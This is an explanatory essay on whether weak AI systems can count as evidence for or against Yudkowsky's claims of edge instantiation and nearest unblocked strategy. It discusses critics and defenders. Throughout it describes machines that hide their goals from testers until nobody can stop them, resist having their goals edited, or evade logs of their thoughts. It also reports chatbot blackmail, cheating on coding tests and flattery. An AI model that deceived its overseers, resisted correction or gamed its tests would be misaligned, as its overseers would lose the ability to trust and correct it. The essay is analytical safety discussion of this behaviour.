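# Can weak AI systems disprove predictions about strong optimizers?

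## What do the two claims say, and where does the capability threshold come in?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their makers intend. Much of its early theory, from about 2000 to the mid-2010s, dealt with systems that nobody had yet built. These systems would be more capable than people, and would search through possible actions and take whichever scored highest on some goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a good deal of this theory and explained part of it on Arbital, an encyclopedia-style website.

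Two of his predictions describe how such a machine will go wrong. Edge instantiation is the claim that the highest-scoring solution tends to be an extreme one that the machine's makers would not recognize as what they meant. Nearest unblocked strategy is the claim that when the makers forbid a bad strategy, the search settles on the most similar strategy still allowed. In both cases, he expected the worst outcomes at a level of capability that no system had reached when he wrote, which raises the question of whether the behaviour of weaker systems can count as evidence for or against the claims.

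### Optimizers, proxies and policy spaces

In Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, Yudkowsky points out that a person trying to open a stuck jar never thinks of using dynamite, because people search only among plans they would find acceptable. A kitchen robot might instead earn points for getting the lid off quickly. Such a robot is an optimizer, meaning a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score highest on some measure. Its points are a proxy, meaning the measure its makers train it or tell it to maximize, as distinct from what they want, which here is an open jar and an undamaged kitchen.

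The robot's policy space is the set of plans it can find and carry out. If it can only grip, twist and run hot water over the lid, the fastest plan is also a good one. If it also has a hammer, the fastest plan is to smash the jar. The proxy is the same in both cases, and only the policy space has grown.

According to Yudkowsky, people often miss the hammer because they confuse a helpful plan with an optimal one. They notice that twisting the lid earns points and conclude that the robot will twist it, but they would first have to show that no other available plan earns more.

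### Edge instantiation

The best-known example began as a serious proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as the values that reinforce their behaviour. Hibbard rejected fixed laws for robots because he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He also warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since that could reward killing unhappy people.

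Yudkowsky replied that the machine would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. He explains in Arbital's *Edge instantiation* that they would be tiny because making each one as small as possible produces the most objects that count as smiling faces. He distinguishes this from simple ambiguity in the word "smile". A machine that picked at random from everything the word covers might or might not surprise its makers, but one that picks the highest-scoring option systematically tends toward the edge of the range.

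Hibbard objected. By the time anyone can build a super-intelligence, Hibbard (2006) argued, it will be feasible to build recognition of human expressions more accurate than any person's, and tiny pictures will not fool it. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, gave two answers:

- Training examples do not settle the category. A set of photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and cars fits a concept of "smile" that excludes molecular faces, and it fits equally well a concept that includes them.
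- Even a recognizer that agreed with Hibbard about every human face would not be enough. A sufficiently capable machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles and copy them.

The second answer matters more for edge instantiation because it applies even if Hibbard's recognizer works: the highest-scoring outcome is still not the one he intended. Hibbard later found a similar fault himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard 2012), he still rejected the smiley-face argument and called it moot, but he conceded that his machine would maximize its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. That plan involves no molecular faces, but it is again a highest-scoring plan that he did not intend.

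Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, gave the general form of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the solution may be highly undesirable. In the smile case, the objective counts faces and ignores their size. The system makes the faces extremely small because matter is limited and large faces use more of it. It would have no reason to change a variable with no such connection to the score, so Russell's "often" is a real qualification. The longer passage quoted in Yudkowsky's *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016) shows that Russell was concerned about the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means success by the designer's own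 stated measure, and not about malice or consciousness.

Yudkowsky tests the obvious remedy, asking for less, with the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom meant to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. In the simplest version on Arbital, a machine replaces the broom and its score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. Its makers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The machine stays under the limit by building other machines, which build more machines that flood the workshop.

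Next the makers try a satisficing goal, which gives no extra reward beyond a level that is good enough. The score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. This fails too, because the machine can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. Its expected score is the probability of success, so a plan that uses a crowd of helpers to keep refilling the cauldron scores higher if it raises that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016, adds that the same goal would do little harm in a machine whose only options were a full cauldron and an empty one, and that the trouble arises when the machine has more options.

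Another remedy limits the search by having the machine accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also passes that test, and some other stage of the machine's processing, such as one that prefers plans taking up less disk space, might favour it. This argument is weaker than the one about probabilities because it shows only that the remedy doesn't rule out flooding. Showing that flooding is likely would require an extra assumption about the other stage.

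Edge instantiation rests on two broader premises. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can be highly capable in pursuit of almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not make it pursue what people meant. The complexity of value thesis holds that what people want is too complex for a short formula. If human values were simple, a system's makers could write them down in full, and the outcome that scored highest on the formula would be exactly what everyone wanted.

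### Nearest unblocked strategy

The 50-kilogram limit is a patch, meaning a penalty, rule or round of training that makers add to remove one observed misbehaviour. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens after the patch. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers have successfully given a machine the goal of human happiness, defined in terms of states of the human brain. For most of the story, they can read its plans and edit its goal.

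| Round | Highest-scoring plan | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organize files, tell jokes, help landladies take out the garbage | None |
| 2 | Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 points for giving humans heroin |
| 3 | Give people cocaine | Penalties for the other prohibited drugs |
| 4 | Research a new drug that is not on the list | A broad category: the AI forcibly giving anyone a psychoactive drug |
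| 5 | Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Extend the category to machines in general |
| 6 | Pay humans to give people heroin | Extend it to any involuntary use of happiness-producing drugs, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| 7 | Run advertisements persuading people to take heroin | A penalty of 100 points for AIs that persuade humans to use drugs |
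| 8 | Take out the garbage again | None, since all seems well |
| 9 | Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, then look after the twitching bodies | None, since the programmers can no longer edit the machine against its will |

In round $i$ of the pattern Yudkowsky describes, the machine has preferences $U_i$, and the programmers dislike the best plan it can find, $X_i$. They add a penalty $P_i$, which produces new preferences $U_{i+1}$, and the machine chooses an acceptable plan. When its policy space later widens, its new best plan, $X_{i+1}$, closely resembles $X_i$ but differs just enough to avoid $P_i$.

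The story covers slightly more than the formula does. Between some rounds the machine becomes smarter, as it does before it thinks of cocaine. But in rounds 5 to 7 Yudkowsky mentions no gain in intelligence. The programmers close one route, and the machine moves to another that was presumably already open to it. A patch can therefore fail immediately or after a later increase in capability, and only the second kind of failure takes a stronger system to observe.

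He argues that the pattern is foreseeable under three preconditions:

- The system must be a consequentialist, choosing actions for their results, or must run some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked plan also favours its neighbours.
- The domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can list all the relevant neighbours. Noughts and crosses fails this condition. If a program dislikes the centre square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is a centre square under another description.
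- The makers must lack a complete specification of value for the domain. Chess is rich, but its rules state exactly which final positions are wins, so a chess programmer does not face an endless series of patches to the definition of winning.

Yudkowsky argues that programmers can't simply tell a system to "make people happy, but not in some worthless way", because "worthless" is hard to define. He compares it to "poisonous", which is one word to a person but covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary. He thinks "worthless" is at least as complicated, and that neither a few patches nor a set of labelled examples is likely to convey it. How much a learning system can pick up from examples is an empirical question, but he bases his answer on the complexity of value rather than on experiments.

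He offers one piece of observational support, from human behaviour. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a close variant that technically complies with the new rule. He admits that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms, but thinks the pattern suggests that the argument holds for at least some agents that meet the preconditions.

### Where the threshold enters

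The threshold is the level of capability at which, according to a claim, the serious failure will begin to appear. A system below that level is called sub-threshold. Arbital's definition of edge instantiation includes the threshold. The proposition is true if the problem turns out to be practically important for "advanced" agents and would return after most naive attempts to correct it. ("Advanced" refers to a list of properties, not a test score.) Yudkowsky adds that the problem is much less severe for agents that are not advanced. He writes that such mistakes might not appear early on, or might appear in a mild form that seemed easy to patch, so people who trusted experiment would wrongly believe they had dealt with them. He names several possible solutions, including machines that care about everything people care about, optimize only to a limited degree, or avoid large effects on the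 world.

The capability threshold was part of Yudkowsky's argument from early on, and he did not add it later to explain away the good behaviour of modern systems. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a 2003 mailing-list message, Hibbard quotes Yudkowsky's view that the 2001 design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the physical means to replace people with tiny mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. *Magical Categories* likewise says that while the machine is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing its programmers. Hibbard replied in 2003 that greater intelligence would improve matters. He argued that a truly intelligent machine would develop a model of the world in which happiness meant family, freedom and meaningful work, and would see drug addiction as a form of unhappiness. The two men therefore disagreed about whether behaviour would get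 better or worse as machines became more capable.

Arbital's *Context disaster* gives the fullest account of the transition. Yudkowsky uses the term for a system that behaves well while weak and badly once strong. He compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel but not from a different one, though they may still reveal something about the second if the two are similar. His example is another machine built to produce smiles. At first it can do so only by performing its tasks well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and discovers that tickling makes people smile, and the programmers patch that. Later it learns about heroin, but by then it can also predict that the programmers would edit its goal if it tried to use the drug, so it behaves reassuringly until nobody can stop it.

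Several things change at the threshold in these stories. The policy space expands to include drastic plans, a change Yudkowsky also expresses formally as a move from a narrow set of policies to a wider one. The machine becomes able to resist correction, which is the main difference between rounds 7 and 9 of the drug example. In the smile story, it also learns to hide its preferences. Throughout, the machine searches for the highest score in the same way. A failure could therefore become catastrophic quite suddenly, even if the tendency behind it had grown slowly for years.

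The same texts also describe weak systems. The machine in the drug example proposes heroin while its programmers can still read its plans and edit its goal, and the tickling incident happens where people can see it. Arbital describes an even simpler case, an early and rather bad chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If that move is forbidden, Yudkowsky suggests, the program may well move the queen to the left edge for the same strange reasons. A precursor is a mild failure of this kind that is visible below the threshold. Many precursors are cases of what researchers now call reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

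These passages support three readings of the claims. One is the graded claim, that failures grow with optimization. The harder a system searches and the wider its policy space, the further its best-scoring plan moves from what its makers wanted, and the more often a patched behaviour returns in a new form. Most rounds of the drug example fit this reading, as does the phrase "much less severe", which implies that weaker agents have the same problem to a smaller degree. If the graded claim is right, systems below the threshold that meet the preconditions should show precursors, and it would be evidence against the claim if those precursors faded as systems improved.

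The threshold claim is that serious failures appear from some level of capability onward and that no precursors need appear before it. Concealment could produce this pattern, but MIRI's transcript describes a case that involves no deception. Suppose a machine's makers try to limit its side effects by penalizing each action according to how many things it disturbs in the machine's model of the world. The penalty seems to work for "a little agent". Then the machine learns Newton's law of gravitation, under which every movement disturbs everything else, however slightly. Every action now carries the same penalty, so the penalty no longer discourages any of them. Testing the machine before it learned the law would not have revealed the problem.

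A long record of good behaviour in weak systems is about as probable if the threshold claim is true as if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is therefore close to one, so the record is little evidence for or against the claim. Concluding more from it requires a linking assumption, a premise that connects what weak systems do with what strong ones will do.

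The design warning is that engineers should not build a machine that maximizes a simple measure and then try to make it safe by listing exceptions. Yudkowsky recommends instead that AI systems work within categories of strategies that people have actively approved. In the comments on the Arbital page, a researcher whom the page's author addresses as Paul accepts nearly all of the reasoning, but he sees it as an argument against one particular approach, which looks so hopeless that reasonable people are unlikely to pursue it. The page's author suspects that they really disagree about whether advanced systems will, at some stage, maximize something over a rich space. He expects that they will, even in the alternative designs that Paul prefers. If Paul is right, well-behaved systems of another design are not evidence against the warning, because it doesn't apply to them.

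## Why do critics call the claims unfalsifiable, and what do defenders answer?

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. Critics have called theories of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable since at least 2015. They usually object to a whole theory. Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy are only parts of that theory, so an objection can be right about the whole without applying to these two claims. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects instead that the claims may be true of a kind of machine nobody will build.

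### Could good behaviour ever be reassuring?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a plan to test a new AI in a sealed environment, across many simulated situations, and release it only if it behaved well. He objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realize it was being tested and act friendly until nobody could stop it. He called this the treacherous turn.

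In 2015 the law lecturer John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared Bostrom's objection to sceptical theism, a reply to the problem of evil. According to the problem of evil, a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, yet some suffering looks pointless. A standard example is a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists agree that the suffering looks pointless but deny that anyone can conclude that it is, because people know too little about what God might be bringing about. Bostrom similarly denies that people can conclude that a machine is safe from the fact that it looks safe. Both arguments rely on a mind whose long-term plans people cannot follow.

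Danaher worries that the treacherous turn leads to a paralysis similar to the one critics see in sceptical theism. Those critics imagine a walker who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If they truly cannot tell whether the suffering serves some greater good, it is unclear whether the walker should call an ambulance. Bostrom allows that a machine might hide its abilities as well as its aims, and might deliberately fail some of the harder tests. Danaher points out that, on that view, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson could already be dangerous and waiting to act.

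He draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them:

- The treacherous turn is absurd. People successfully rely on past behaviour whenever they use technology. To doubt it in the case of AI is like David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically sound and which everyone rightly ignores.
- Bostrom is not worried enough. If nobody can recognize a safe machine, all AI research should stop, since even its apparent benefits might be part of a longer plan.

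Danaher gives one reason to favour the second conclusion. If God made everything, everything is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas observing a machine in a test environment gives people much less evidence of the machine's intentions. He thinks participants in the debate have to settle how probable a scenario must be before it changes what people do.

Yudkowsky answered an early version of this objection, and Arbital has both his answer and a response to Danaher's paper. Suppose a stranger promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday provides little evidence of honesty, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an honest person, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Yudkowsky argues that short-term good behaviour is similarly not strong evidence about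 a machine that can work out what its testers hope to see.

Yudkowsky denies that this leads to Hume's kind of doubt about whether the future will resemble the past. People have a particular reason to suspect a stranger who stands to gain ten billion dollars, but none to expect the mass of the electron to change next year. A con man's motive for a warm handshake is also easy to work out, while explanations of how malaria serves some greater good are strained. Yudkowsky says he would be reassured by evidence from a permanent log of a machine's thoughts, which programmers could use to catch its first intention to hide them before it was able to.

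This reply removes much of the paralysis. For example, it gives no reason to suspect Watson if Watson cannot model its testers and plan around them. But the log helps only if it starts early enough. Danaher quotes Bostrom's warning that a machine that suspects surveillance could adjust its thinking accordingly. Arbital concedes that some of the arguments against trusting outward behaviour also apply to internal evidence that a machine could try to obscure.

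### What if the machine isn't hiding anything?

Yudkowsky's reply depends on the con man already intending to steal. Edge instantiation needs no such intention, and Arbital expresses the difference in symbols. Let $V$ measure what people really want, with zero as the value of never running the machine. At an early time $t$, the machine follows the plan that scores best on its own goal $U$ within a narrow policy space $\Pi_1$. At a later time $u$, it does the same within a wider policy space $\Pi_2$. The table shows whether the expected value of $V$ is positive or negative in each case.

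| | Programmers' estimate at $t$ | Machine's estimate at $t$ | Machine's estimate at $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More options, more problems | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Treacherous turn | Positive | Negative | Negative |

The two cases differ only in the machine's estimate at $t$. In a treacherous turn, the machine already predicts that its strategy will end badly for people. In the case Yudkowsky calls "more options, more problems", the machine and its programmers both expect the current plan to turn out well, but problems start when the machine finds new plans that score higher. Edge instantiation is an example of the second case.

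He describes another group of failures that also involve no deceit, in which more computation makes some part of the machine behave strangely. For instance, a machine might start to consider far-fetched theories of the universe and let tiny probabilities of enormous effects dominate its decisions.

If the machine is not being deceptive, programmers would find no plot in a log of its thoughts, because it has not yet thought of the harmful plan. They would have to examine the goal itself and work out what that goal would favour if the machine had more options. But they can learn more from this machine's behaviour than from a deceptive one's, because it has nothing to hide and pursues the best-scoring plan it can find. If it leaves alone harmful shortcuts that are already within its reach and would raise its score on the suspected goal, that is evidence against its having that goal.

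How well such evidence generalizes to a far wider policy space is a separate question that depends on how similar the two situations are. Even so, Danaher's objection weakens the case for edge instantiation much less than the case for the treacherous turn. Anyone who explains a machine's good behaviour by saying that it might be pretending is defending the treacherous turn rather than edge instantiation.

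Yudkowsky also lists more ordinary reasons why testing might fail. The fastest projects might not be careful ones, and developers might lower their standards. He compares the second problem to writing a sorting program by generating random code and keeping only the programs that sort correctly. In practice nothing would pass, and eventually somebody would get frustrated and relax the test. These claims are about people and organizations, so ordinary evidence can count for or against them without a machine above the threshold.

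### What has the underlying theory predicted?

In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about the theory behind such claims in a series of written conversations, which Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares moderated. Much of the argument concerned expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and prefers the plan with the highest total. Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy both describe systems that behave roughly this way.

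Ngo began with an earlier forecast by Yudkowsky, who had written at length about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI becomes more capable by redesigning itself. AI instead made rapid progress because developers applied far more computing power. Yudkowsky agreed that he had overlooked this possibility, but maintained that his argument was still correct about self-improvement and that other things had merely happened first.

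Ngo replied that the argument assumed, without stating it, that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. If that premise was false, a correct argument about the wrong subject became an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud. The threshold claim has the same premise, so it matters in practice only if the strong AI systems that people eventually build are optimizers of the kind it describes.

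Yudkowsky granted that another surprise might come before human-level AI, but he thought it was a mistake to expect a specific surprise with specific benefits. He compared this to hoping to win a lottery because the first ball matches.

Ngo then asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky gave several answers:

- Evolution shaped people to run around the savanna, and they also went to the moon.
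- Evolutionary psychology specifically predicts that people will enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed by this, because everybody knew it already.
- If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, that person will look for a new way that bypasses the regulation.
- A large network that people train until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes and probabilities, and will use those weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

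Only the last answer is an advance prediction about AI, and Ngo pointed out that he had asked for successful predictions. The answer about regulation is nearest unblocked strategy applied to people, so Yudkowsky was supporting the general theory with the same observation he had used to support the specific claim. The observation is fair, but people knew it long before anyone derived it from a theory of optimizers.

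Ngo agreed that a theory deserves some credit for fitting known facts. But he worried that people easily overestimate how well a theory fits what they have already seen, and he thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He also found it strange that a theory could make such strong claims about things nobody could verify without helping people understand anything they could check.

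Yudkowsky answered that the world contains only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who declines to reason from them will end up relying on some unstated theory. He said he was less confident in his conclusions than in thermodynamics, and that he would have loved to have detailed predictions confirmed by experiment. He also complained that people demand predictions selectively. He said that much of an essay he and Ngo had discussed on the speed of AI progress explained why its theories need not fit even past data.

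Yudkowsky did accept the standard when it counted against him. In another conversation with Ngo, he called GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, some evidence for a rival view held by Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. His reason was that Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about the model.

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky also described the threshold in unusually concrete terms. He doubted that anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cellular level without the world ending. He suggested that the critical ability was something like inventing a whole engineering discipline in a field with no detailed simulations that run on little computing power. He added that it is hard to foresee which tasks each level of ability will make possible. In 2014, for example, he had not predicted that AI would master Go two years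 later. He could therefore describe a task beyond the threshold, but not how much simpler a task could be and still require crossing it.

### Would a failed prediction count against it?

In the discussion that followed, the researcher John Wentworth made a set of predictions about bacteria. He offered them as advance predictions because he had seen no experimental results on them.

A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, but running both reactions at once would waste energy. Wentworth argued that expected utility theory extends this obvious point to a whole network of reactions. It should be possible to assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses, or at least does not speed up, any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs.

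The simple cycle shows how this works. Suppose that making B uses up A and some energy, while making A uses up only B. If the cell promotes both reactions, the values must satisfy:

$$v_B \geq v_A + v_{\text{energy}} \quad\text{and}\quad v_A \geq v_B$$

Together these imply that energy has zero or negative value. Since energy is valuable to the cell, the cell should suppress one of the reactions. Wentworth made a similar but less developed prediction about stored resources such as fat, whose value should be a probability-weighted average of their values in the environments the organism might meet later. He said a likely exception is when cells burn energy to hold a signalling chemical at a steady level, which has no value in the simple model.

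Wentworth expected that if the prediction turned out to be wrong, biologists would probably find the organism doing something useful that nobody had yet understood. Another participant objected that the theory would then survive a false prediction. Wentworth answered that this expectation was falsifiable too. If biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new, that would be a very big strike against the theory.

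Scientists often reason this way, and it is legitimate when they can finish the search. A physicist who sees an engine that seems to break the laws of thermodynamics looks for a hidden energy source before giving up the laws. But a hidden energy source is fairly specific, while "something useful" could cover almost any biological function. Wentworth's answer is convincing to the extent that biologists can agree in advance on when to stop looking.

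Even complete success with bacteria would leave open whether expected utility theory applies to other systems. Ngo said that the theory is well defined in limited artificial settings, but that outside them it may be only an evocative metaphor. For example, money flows and economies can be turbulent, but that does not make fluid dynamics a theory of the economy. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was applying the wrong standard. He regarded expected utility as closer to probability theory than to Newton's theory of gravity, and said the right question was how we know that a particular system resembles the abstraction.

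To answer Ngo's objection, defenders of the two claims still need evidence that trained AI systems search for high-scoring plans in the relevant way, not proof that expected utility theory is useful in general. Neither bacteria nor the moon landings can provide that evidence.

### Does the theory explain everything after the fact?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge of unfalsifiability most directly, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the company Mechanize and open by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the outcome. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained with anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

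Barnett and colleagues want evidence for the theory that predicts a hostile superintelligence, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand an example of one. If a theory about deep learning, the method behind today's AI, makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or predict that systems with today's command of language would be easy to make friendly. Once the evidence was in, they say, the pair declared it compatible with what they had always thought.

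In their November 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a chatbot's friendly statements are weak evidence, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it made them. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be poisoned, and people share food for many motives, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence.

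The comparison with the coworker leaves out training. Developers adjust a chatbot until it sounds friendly, so it would probably sound friendly whatever its intentions, while nobody has trained the coworker to bring cookies. This makes a chatbot's friendliness weaker evidence of good intentions, but not evidence of bad ones. Barnett and colleagues are right that the claim of a sinister motive needs its own evidence.

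Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some support in an online appendix, which lists six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extreme flattery from ChatGPT after an update. They say the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" would predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human. They argue that the list fits a theory of human drives better, because people blackmail, cheat and flatter.

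This point may weaken the argument about alien drives, but it has little force against edge instantiation or nearest unblocked strategy, because neither requires a non-human motive. A coding system that cheats on its tests is reward hacking, even though students cheat too. Barnett and colleagues name reward hacking and sycophancy among the most plausible future risks because existing systems already show them. They therefore accept that the kind of behaviour the graded claim treats as a precursor occurs, but disagree about how far it will go.

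The critics' charge of explaining everything afterwards is partly right. It doesn't apply to the threshold, which Yudkowsky had described by 2003, but it does apply to how he and Soares handle evidence from chatbots. They count misbehaviour in current systems as support for the theory, but treat good behaviour as too noisy to count against it. A theory that gains support when systems misbehave must lose at least a little when they behave well. The two amounts may be very different, but readers can't tell how different without knowing how much misbehaviour the theory led Yudkowsky and Soares to expect.

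When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, readers made several replies:

- Logical arguments count as well as observations. One reader said there are good reasons to think the relevant behaviours will not appear, or will be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. If a person can work out a deceptive strategy that current models cannot carry out, that is enough reason for concern about later models that could.
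- The same reader gave human evolution as a case in which a failure came late. Evolution selected for having children, but people stopped pursuing as many children as possible once they became highly capable.
- The reader also complained that sceptics dismiss laboratory demonstrations as artificial, even when the researchers only wanted to show that a behaviour was plausible.
- Another reader called alien preferences a red herring. A single human being with superhuman intelligence would also be dangerous, because people want different things.

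The first reply mostly restates the threshold claim. It explains why weak systems might look harmless but gives no evidence that strong ones will be harmful. The complaint about laboratory demonstrations is stronger. If sceptics dismiss misbehaviour as artificial when researchers induce it and as human when it arises by itself, their own view becomes hard to test. They could avoid this by saying beforehand what kind of demonstration would change their minds.

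One participant, who agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares should use more empirical evidence, suggested bets and offered to stake up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed consequences. A bet requires both sides to name an observation in advance, but a bet on timelines would test how soon powerful AI arrives, not how its plans would go wrong.

### Will anyone build such a machine?

In comments on Arbital's page about nearest unblocked strategy, Paul Christiano accepts most of the reasoning but doubts that reasonable people will build a maximizer and patch it with penalties. If he is right, the prediction is true but doesn't apply to any system that reasonable people would build.

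Christiano thinks this explains part of the apparent disagreement between Yudkowsky and other researchers. When Yudkowsky calls a problem serious and someone else disagrees, that person may mean only that sensible designs will avoid it. Christiano expects reasonable people to work on designs that are sound, or that fail for subtle reasons. More generally, he has little confidence in any makeshift proxy for human values, including "Do this, but not that."

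Christiano's preferred alternative is an agent that does what people would approve of, but Yudkowsky suspected that this agent would turn out to be a maximizer too. After the exchange, Yudkowsky said he would edit the page to state the conditions under which the problem arises. Stating these conditions makes the claim narrower and easier to test, since researchers can check whether a system meets them before treating its behaviour as evidence.

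Barnett and colleagues say that OpenAI made its language models more controllable without discovering any general solution to alignment. In their account, OpenAI deployed the models, observed problems and patched them over successive versions. This is close to the routine that Christiano predicted sensible developers would avoid.

The two processes differ, however. In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers add penalties to an explicit goal and leave the rest of it alone. When a company retrains a language model, it may change the model's behaviour far beyond the examples it corrects, so a patch could remove the general tendency as well as one instance of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether patches do this in practice. The comparison does show that Christiano's objection depends on what developers build, which can change, and that agreeing that one design is foolish cannot settle it.

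### Why might the decisive test have to wait?

Defenders of the threshold claim need to explain why the failures that matter most should come so late. In a passage of their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares base their explanation on the consequences of failure. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, but the ideas have to work on the first try after that point.

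Under this argument, tests on weak systems count as evidence, but passing them is not enough, because people may not survive to try again if the next test fails. A good record might justify 95% confidence, for instance, that a method will carry over to a strong system. That would be enough for most products, but not for a machine whose failure would be irreversible.

In 2022 Soares had already proposed a mechanism for a sudden failure, which he called the "sharp left turn". He argued that an AI's capabilities may at some point begin to carry over to many new domains while its alignment does not, and that methods that had worked until then would stop working. In 2023 Thane Ruthenis went further, arguing that current AI systems provide nearly no data relevant to the alignment of human-level general AI, because the classic arguments concern a kind of system that does not yet exist.

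If current systems provide nearly no data about the threshold claim, as Ruthenis holds, then well-behaved chatbots barely count against it, but most of the observations people cite in its favour barely count either, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Defenders can't consistently use such cases as evidence while dismissing the good behaviour of similar systems.

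Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp division into before and after because they see a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that can take over the world. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which also could not easily conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar range, able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, while developers observe problems and correct them. They argue similarly that genetically enhanced humans might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but that people would see many intermediate stages first.

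Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of objection with a story about dragons. In it, slow growth does little to help people who enslave young dragons, because the adults will one day join together and roast their captors. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, since dragons don't exist. But the story does identify a condition their own argument depends on, which is that the dangerous tendency must appear while people can still correct it. That condition could fail if a system conceals its aims or finds its harmful plans only near the end of its growth.

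In the 2021 conversations, Soares had identified this as one of the main points of disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He asked whether there would be a fairly long period with AI systems that were not yet frightening, in which people could learn to align the frightening ones. Ngo placed much of his hope in such a period. Soares thought Yudkowsky seemed confident that humanity would not pass through it slowly, but Yudkowsky replied that his view allowed a slow passage and that he would have no right to complain if one happened.

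Two months later he added that he had understated his confidence, and that he would be very pleasantly surprised if the world spent five years with AI systems that could dramatically raise economic output and people used them to do so. This is about as close as he comes in the exchange to saying what would surprise him. But it concerns the pace and use of AI, and even a long period with such systems would not show whether the best-scoring plans of a much stronger system were safe.

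### Is the claim a forecast or a rule of design?

Defenders can also give up the forecast and keep the design warning. Arbital describes an agent as really safe when it could do anything but chooses to do what the programmer wants. Under Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, designers should ask what a program would do if it could bring about any outcome. If it would do something terrible, the design is safe only while the program is too weak to find or carry out such a plan.

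A designer can apply this test to a machine that does not exist, and critics can challenge the result before any machine reaches the threshold. The argument fails if someone can show that the best-scoring outcome would be acceptable even over the widest policy space. The heroin story can be challenged in the same way. Arbital notes that its ending might not be fatal if the machine kept checking new plans with its users and letting programmers edit its goals. Yudkowsky advises against depending on those safeguards to contain a goal that was wrong from the start.

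The design warning has this strength, but it predicts much less. A machine could fail the omnipotence test without ever coming near the abilities that would make it dangerous. A thermostat, for example, would presumably fail if its goal of a steady temperature were taken literally enough. The warning by itself also cannot support a high probability of human extinction. It is hard to apply to a large neural network, because the test requires knowing the system's goal, and training does not produce a goal that programmers can simply read.

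Each objection therefore has a different effect on the three readings of the claims.

| Objection | Graded claim | Threshold claim | Design warning |
|---|---|---|---|
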